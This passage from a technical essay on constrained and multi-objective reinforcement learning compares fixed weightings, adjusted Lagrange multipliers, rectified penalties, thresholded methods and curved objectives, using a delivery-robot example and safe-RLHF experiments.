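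Skalse and Abate's theorem depends on the difference between making one policy the best and ranking all policies correctly. If the task is only to reach one desired policy, and that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, some reward always makes it the best. The designer could reward the agent for copying that policy, but would first have to work out what the policy is. Skalse and Abate therefore require the reward to rank all policies correctly, since training in a complex task seldom reaches the best one and the reward must still guide the agent sensibly among the others.

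Under that stricter definition, they prove that if a goal depends only on the average totals of the given rewards, and no weighted sum of those rewards can express it, then no other single reward that depends only on the current state and action can express it either. Except in trivial cases, such rewards therefore cannot express maximising the worse of two totals, putting one objective strictly before another, or maximising one total subject to a minimum on another.

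The theorem doesn't cover goals that depend on more than those averages. If a manager would give up 8 parcels to avoid one day over the limit, a reward of parcels minus 8 for each such day expresses this exactly. That reward is a single number but not a weighted sum of parcels and near-misses, because two robots with the same average near-misses can have very different numbers of days over the limit.

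| What the manager wants | A weighted sum of parcels and near-misses? | Any single reward? |
|---|---|---|
| A constant price for each near-miss | Yes | Yes |
| A constant price for each day over the limit | No | Yes, if the reward can depend on the day's count |
| An average within the limit, then as many parcels as possible | No | No |
| No day over the limit, then as many parcels as possible | No | Not for ranking every policy, but a large penalty can select the best one |

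The claim that a suitable reward exists is therefore much weaker than the claim that adding up the available terms will produce one. Someone can accept Sutton's hypothesis for the manager's goal in the second row and still expect every λ on near-misses to fail.

Researchers disagree about the condition in that row, that the reward can depend on the day's count. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount of 0.5 or more, a reward based on the current state and action can't in general reproduce a curved function of the total return, such as one that makes each extra loss hurt more than the last. They concede that it can when every state records how the agent got there, but object that building such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward fails when the environment changes. Bowling and colleagues consider it legitimate to add the missing history to the state.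 For the delivery robot, a counter that resets each morning is enough. The robot needs to see the counter too, or it can't tell when one more near-miss would put it over the limit.

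## What can replace a fixed weighting, and what does each replacement cost?

The site manager wants as many parcels as possible with at most 5 near-misses on any day. No penalty weight on near-misses selects the careful robot, but several other scoring rules do.

| Rule, applied to each day | Idle | Careful | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most parcels among robots with at most 5 near-misses | 0 | 3 | Over the limit |
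| Parcels minus 2 for each near-miss above 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Parcels × (10 − near-misses) | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Larger of the shortfalls from 10 parcels and 0 near-misses (lower is better) | 10 | 7 | 10 |

The manager's plain limit of 5 doesn't have to be exact, because any daily limit from 4 up to just under 10 selects the careful robot.

A rectified penalty is zero up to the limit and λ for each near-miss beyond it. The fast robot goes over by 5 and scores 10 − 5λ, so the careful robot wins at any λ above 1.4. The designer can safely set λ high because the careful robot never exceeds the limit. The range of λ that works is narrower if near-misses come at random. Suppose the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent rare events, with the same averages of 4 and 10. The careful robot then exceeds the limit of 5 on about 21% of days, and its average excess over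 all days is 0.41 near-misses. It now wins only for λ between about 1.5 and 7.3, and the idle robot wins above that range.

In the product rule, the factor 10 − C measures how far C is below 10, the level at which deliveries count for nothing. An agent scores zero if either factor is zero, so both extremes lose. The designer still has to choose the 10. With 15 instead, the fast robot wins, scoring 10 × 5 = 50 to the careful one's 3 × 11 = 33. The careful robot wins for any value between 4 and about 12.6.

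The bottom row is Chebyshev scalarisation with equal weights. If each near-miss counts w times as much as a missing parcel, the careful robot wins for any w between 0.7 and 2.5. The designer still has to choose the weights, but here a broad range of them leads to the compromise.

### Scoring each day or scoring the average

Each of these rules gives a different answer if the designer applies it to averages over many days and the robot can toss a coin each morning to decide whether to work fast or stay idle. This robot averages 5 parcels and 5 near-misses. The product of those averages is 25, higher than the careful robot's 18. Its larger shortfall is 5, smaller than the careful robot's 7. A limit of 5 on average near-misses also allows the coin toss, and the robot that uses it delivers an average of 5 parcels, compared with the careful robot's 3.

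Scoring each day first and then averaging the scores reverses the result. Every fast day and every idle day has a product of 0 and a larger shortfall of 10, so the coin toss has those same averages, and the careful robot scores better.

*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* calls the average of the daily scores the expected scalarised return, and the score of the averages the scalarised expected return. It uses medical treatment as an example of when the first is suitable, because a patient goes through a treatment once and cares about the balance of cure and side effects in that one course. The two returns are equal under a weighted sum, so designers who have only used weighted sums may never have had to choose between them.

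### Adjusting the multiplier during training

When the limit really is on an average, the usual method is the adjusted weight that Tessler and colleagues and Dai and colleagues used. It repeats three steps:

1. Train the policy for a while on the task reward minus λ times the cost.
2. Measure the policy's average cost C over recent episodes.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(C − limit)), where the step size η (eta) sets how fast λ moves.

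The penalty rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. Suppose the site's limit of 5 applied to the average, η were 0.06, and retraining found the best policy for the current λ every night.

| Day | λ that day | Best policy | Near-misses | λ for the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 10 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | Fast | 10 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | Fast | 10 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | Fast | 10 | 1.2 |
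| 5 | 1.2 | Idle | 0 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.9 | Fast | 10 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 1.2 | Idle | 0 | 0.9 |

From day 5 the robot alternates forever between fast and idle. Over the long run it averages 5 parcels and 5 near-misses, the best any policy can do under this limit. But the designer ships a fast robot if the updates stop on day 6 and an idle one if they stop on day 7. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues warn that, in general, nobody can stop the updates and claim that the current policy is close to optimal.

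In real training, the policy lags behind the multiplier. In their experiment with an ordinary adaptive method on a task of dividing time between regions, one multiplier passed its switching point after about 382,000 practice runs, but the policy didn't change until about 390,000. The multiplier kept climbing while the network relearned its behaviour. Belouadah and colleagues describe the same lag more generally. The agent is unsafe while the multiplier λ is still small, then too cautious once λ has grown large, until λ falls again.

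Their remedy adds a penalty that applies only when the cost exceeds its limit and grows with the excess. The penalty is weaker where a small change in the policy changes the cost a lot, because a strong push there would overshoot. They prove that adding it leaves the solutions of the constrained problem unchanged, and they report faster recovery from violations than rival methods in navigation and locomotion tasks.

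The extra term also adds some of the curvature that a weighted sum lacks. If it equals half the square of the average excess and the robot can mix fast and idle days, the best policy at λ = 0.9 is to go fast on 51% of days. Under the plain weighted sum, it would be to go fast every day. At λ = 1.2 the best policy is still to idle every day, because the extra term is zero below the limit.

Whether λ settles also depends on how the designer defines the cost. Suppose the cost is 1 for a day with more than 5 near-misses and 0 otherwise, the limit is zero such days, and η is 0.6. The fast robot exceeds the limit on each of the first twelve days, so λ climbs to 7.2. The careful robot then scores 3 against the fast robot's 2.8, and because its cost is zero, λ stops changing and the careful robot stays ahead. However, training includes twelve bad days, and λ can never fall because no cost is below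 the limit of zero. A run of bad days caused by noise would leave the penalty too high permanently.

### Running the updates while the agent works

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give up on a single final policy and use the alternation as a method. They call the method state augmentation because λ becomes part of the state the agent sees.

In training, the designer draws values of λ at random, gives the policy each value as an extra input, and rewards it with the weighted sum for that value. Any ordinary training algorithm works, and λ doesn't follow the update rule during training. For the robots, this produces one policy that works fast when its input is below 1 and stands idle when its input is above 1. In use, λ starts at zero and the update rule runs after every stretch of work. The table of days is then the trained robot's working schedule, and alternating between fast work and idleness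 keeps its average on the limit.

Here λ tracks how far the robot has exceeded its allowance of near-misses. After day 4 the robot has had 40 near-misses against an allowance of 20, and multiplying the excess of 20 by η gives the new λ, 1.2. A large excess makes λ high enough to send the robot back to its dock until the excess shrinks. Keeping λ from falling below zero stops the robot from building up unlimited unused allowance during a long safe period and then using it all at once.

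The method comes with a theorem. Suppose some policy meets every limit with room to spare, the rewards are bounded, and the average over each stretch of work is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run average. Then the long-run averages meet the limits with probability one, and the average task return falls short of the best possible by at most

η × B² / 2

where B is the largest distance between the cost and its limit. For the robot, B is 5, so the loss is at most 0.06 × 25 / 2 = 0.75 parcels a day. Cutting η to 0.006 brings the bound down to 0.075, but λ then rises by only 0.03 a day, and the robot works fast for 34 days before it first stays in.

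In the main experiment by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, an agent moved around a square area with four regions, where it had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time, respectively. After a million training iterations, they ran the policy 100 times for 200,000 steps each, with the updates switched on, and every run met all four requirements. The test was small, with a simple learner and no physical risk, but the method produced a required balance that no fixed weights can teach.

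The guarantee covers only averages, and the augmented robot on the delivery site breaks the daily limit every other day. The robot also needs an accurate count of near-misses for as long as it operates. If its sensor missed half of them, it would work fast every day. Another option is to keep every policy from training and draw one at random each morning. This requires no count of near-misses, but it does require storing a very large number of networks. Averaging their parameters into one network would not solve the storage problem, because the averaged network may not behave like the average of the originals.

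### Charging only for harm above the limit

A rectified penalty also helps with language models. In the boiled egg example, a fixed weight could favour a padded refusal over a safe recipe. The rectified penalty is zero for both replies, so the more helpful recipe gets the higher reward at every λ.

Applying the rule to each reply also keeps a very safe reply from offsetting a dangerous one. Peng and colleagues count only the part of each score above zero. In their example, replies with harm scores of −10 and 5 then contribute 0 and 5, and the average of 2.5 exceeds the limit of zero.

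Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, combine a rectified penalty with a weight that never changes. Their training objective is

average helpfulness − λ × max(0, average harm − limit)

They object that an adjusted multiplier needs constant tuning and meets its limit only on average over training, and that averaging the parameters of large models isn't useful. They prove that the best policy under their objective is at least as helpful as the best policy within the limit, and that it exceeds the limit by at most ε (epsilon) if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible helpfulness score. If R is 5 and the designer tolerates an excess of 0.1, a λ of at least 50 is enough.

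The proof assumes that the best policy within the limit scores at least zero on helpfulness, but learned scores can be negative. If they range from −R to R, λ must be twice as large for the same argument to hold.

The penalty in this objective acts on the average over all replies. The harm score runs from 0 to 1, so with a limit of 0.5, a reply scoring 0.1 can offset one scoring 0.8, because their average is 0.45. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't enforce safety reply by reply, and argue that a limit on the worst possible reply would make training brittle. Peng and colleagues' average of the excesses falls between these two approaches. After training, Pandit and colleagues do apply the penalty to individual replies. The model writes ten candidates, and a program picks the one with the best penalised score. On 80 prompts, a human expert judged 73 of the picks both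 safe and helpful, compared with 44 when the candidates came from Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF model.

Pandit and colleagues also replaced the harm scorer. Dai and colleagues' cost model learns mostly from comparisons between replies, because five replies give ten comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe labels. When both replies in a pair are safe, the comparison still pushes the slightly worse one towards unsafe. On 1,000 test replies, that model marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. A scorer trained only on the labels marked 22 of them as unsafe and missed 8 of the 534 unsafe replies.

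Another experiment separates the effects of the two changes. Human evaluators judged four models' replies to prompts from Pandit and colleagues' own test set.

| Harm scorer | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues' | Adjusted multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Dai and colleagues' | Fixed and rectified | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Labels only | Adjusted multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
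| Labels only | Fixed and rectified | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new penalty raises safety by 6 points with the old scorer and 18 with the new one, so it seems to help mainly when the harm scores are accurate. In a separate comparison on 1,172 prompts, people preferred the new model to the Safe RLHF model 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting ties as half. Those margins are much smaller than one would expect from the table. The method's designers also wrote many of the prompts, and built the test set around the keyword errors and jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) that they wanted to fix.

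The fixed λ also needed tuning. At λ = 30, every reply in the test scored as safe, but many useful replies became much less helpful. With λ varying between 3 and 10, nearly half of the harmful replies to jailbreak prompts moved into the safe range, and many others remained unsafe. In theory, any λ above the threshold works, but in practice the harm scores and the estimate of the average are noisy, so borderline replies sometimes incur the penalty. Random near-misses caused the same problem for the careful robot, which returned to the dock when λ was high enough.

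### Why the agent needs a memory

With a weighted sum, the step scores add up to the day's score. This doesn't hold for rectified penalties, products or distances. For example, if a rectified penalty applies only above 5 near-misses, a morning with 3 and an afternoon with 4 each get no penalty, but the whole day is 2 over the limit.

Standard algorithms estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of what follows. With a daily limit, the value of what follows depends on how many near-misses have already happened. Suppose a robot at the dock can make one last delivery, which would add 1 parcel and cause 2 near-misses. A parcel is worth 1, and the penalty is 2 for each near-miss above 5. If the robot has had 2 near-misses so far, it should go, because the day will end with 4. If it has had 4, it should stay, because the day would end with 6 and the penalty of 2 would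 exceed the parcel's value. Its position and the waiting parcel are the same in both cases, so it also needs the near-miss count to choose correctly.

The daily counter from the previous section solves this. With the count in the state, the designer can apply the penalty λ at each near-miss after the fifth, so the penalties add up to the right total and ordinary algorithms work again. But the agent then has more states to learn. A table of values needs separate entries for counts of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and 5 or more, which makes it six times as large. Two such limits make it 36 times as large. The product rule needs both totals, and if each ranges from 0 to 10, there are 121 combinations for every position on the site.

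Thresholded methods apply the safety limit when the agent chooses an action. *gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) describes the best-known one, thresholded lexicographic ordering. The agent keeps a separate estimate for each objective and ignores any improvement in safety beyond the threshold. It compares actions on safety first, then compares task return only among those that tie. With the threshold at 5 near-misses, the idle and careful robots tie on safety, the fast robot loses, and the careful robot wins on parcels. Dornheim's own method trains a single network that takes the thresholds as an input, so a manager can change the limit without retraining.

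Dornheim notes that the method applies only when episodes have an end and the quantity being limited arrives entirely at the last step. Near-misses happen throughout the day, so a designer would have to track their count in the state and apply the penalty when the day ends.

Keeping a running count doesn't solve the problems that chance events cause. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* uses a small game called Space Traders, in which a ship must deliver cargo to another planet and return with the payment. Each leg of the trip has three options, which differ in their chance of success and average time.

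| Leg | Indirect route | Direct route | Teleporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward | 100%, time 12 | 90%, time 5.5 | 85%, time 0 |
| Return | 100%, time 10 | 90%, time 7.9 | 85%, time 0 |

The aim is to minimize average time while keeping at least an 88% chance of completing the trip. The best fixed plan takes the direct route out and the indirect route back, which succeeds 90% of the time and has an average time of 14.5.

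A thresholded learner finds a different plan. At the far planet, it rejects the teleporter because its 85% success rate is below the 88% threshold. It picks the direct return, which passes at 90% and is faster than the indirect one. With a 90% return, only the indirect outward route keeps the whole trip above 88%, so the learner goes out indirectly and returns directly. This plan also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9, so the plan it missed is faster and equally likely to succeed.

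The ship can't solve this problem by remembering its past rewards. The success reward comes only at the end, so its total is still zero at the far planet, whatever the ship did before. The right choice there depends on the risk of failing on the way out, which this total doesn't reflect because ships that fail never reach the planet. The threshold applies to the average over all trips, but the learner decides from what it can see on one trip. Methods that evaluate whole policies avoid this problem. They either search over policies directly, which takes many complete trials, or plan with a model of the environment's probabilities, which has to be good.

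### Curved objectives in deep reinforcement learning

A formula that ranks finished policies correctly may still work poorly for training them. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reports a series of failed attempts with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. PPO compares an action's new probability with its old one and removes the incentive to change it further once the ratio leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Designers tune that range for a learning signal whose strength stays steady.

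One attempt used a smooth formula meant to put more weight on whichever objective was doing worst. When the formula curved sharply, almost all the weight landed on one objective and training became unstable. When it curved gently, it was nearly a weighted sum again, and no setting in between worked across the tasks. Another attempt gave each objective a weight equal to one over its margin above a worst-case value, which amounts to gradient ascent on the product of the margins. If the worst case is zero parcels, a robot averaging half a parcel a day has a weight of 2 on parcels, but a noisy estimate of 0.2 parcels raises the weight to 5. Capping the weights steadied training but removed the property that had made the product attractive.

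The paper gives no figures for these trials, which all used PPO, and the conclusion favours the paper's own method, which keeps the weighted sum. The paper's limitations section also proposes adding a Chebyshev formula in future work. Other results are more encouraging for curved objectives. Pandit and colleagues also trained with PPO, and their rectified penalty worked. At any moment it is an ordinary weighted sum, with a weight of λ if the average is over the limit and zero otherwise, so it may disturb PPO less than a formula whose weights change with every batch. The best method on the hardest problems in Jiang and colleagues' simulated city also used a curved formula, though it fell far short of the ideal.

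If some weight does select the compromise but training has missed it, the objective doesn't need to change. The paper's own method addresses this case by having PPO limit each objective's update separately before applying the weights. Suppose an action scores +1 for speed and −0.9 for energy, with weights of one half each, so the weighted signal is +0.05. If the action is already more than 20% likelier than before, standard PPO makes no change because the combined signal is positive. Limiting each objective separately removes the push from speed but keeps the −0.45 from energy, so training still discourages the action for wasting power. On a simulated humanoid with rewards for speed and for saving energy, removing the separate limits cut the hypervolume from 3.76 to 1.50 (in units of 100,000), and the agent ended with the same outcome whatever weights the user gave it.

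### Choosing the limit and the method

All the methods with limits still require someone to choose a number, and that choice may be harder to avoid than the choice of a weight because a limit is easier to understand. A limit of 3 near-misses a day allows only the idle robot, and a limit of 10 allows the fast one. A manager may also set requirements that can't be met together. No mixture of the three robots averages 6 parcels with at most 5 near-misses, so if a designer imposed both requirements, both multipliers would rise without bound.

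An adjusted multiplier gives a partial check on the limit. With the average limit at 5, λ stays around 1, so allowing one more near-miss a day would add about one more parcel. A manager who finds one parcel per near-miss absurdly high or low should reconsider the limit.

| What the manager requires | Method that fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A constant price for each incident | Fixed penalty | Someone must know the price |
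| No violations at all | Large fixed penalty on each violation | Slow learning, and an idle agent if no useful policy is safe |
| A limit on the average over many episodes | Adjusted multiplier that keeps running in use | Single episodes can be extreme |
| A limit in every episode | Rectified penalty on the episode's total, with a running count in the state | A larger state, and a λ to tune when incidents are random |
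| A minimum success rate in a task with chance events | Policy search or planning that scores whole policies | Many full trials or a good model |
| A balance with no firm limit | Product or Chebyshev formula, scored per episode | A reference point to choose, and possibly unstable training |
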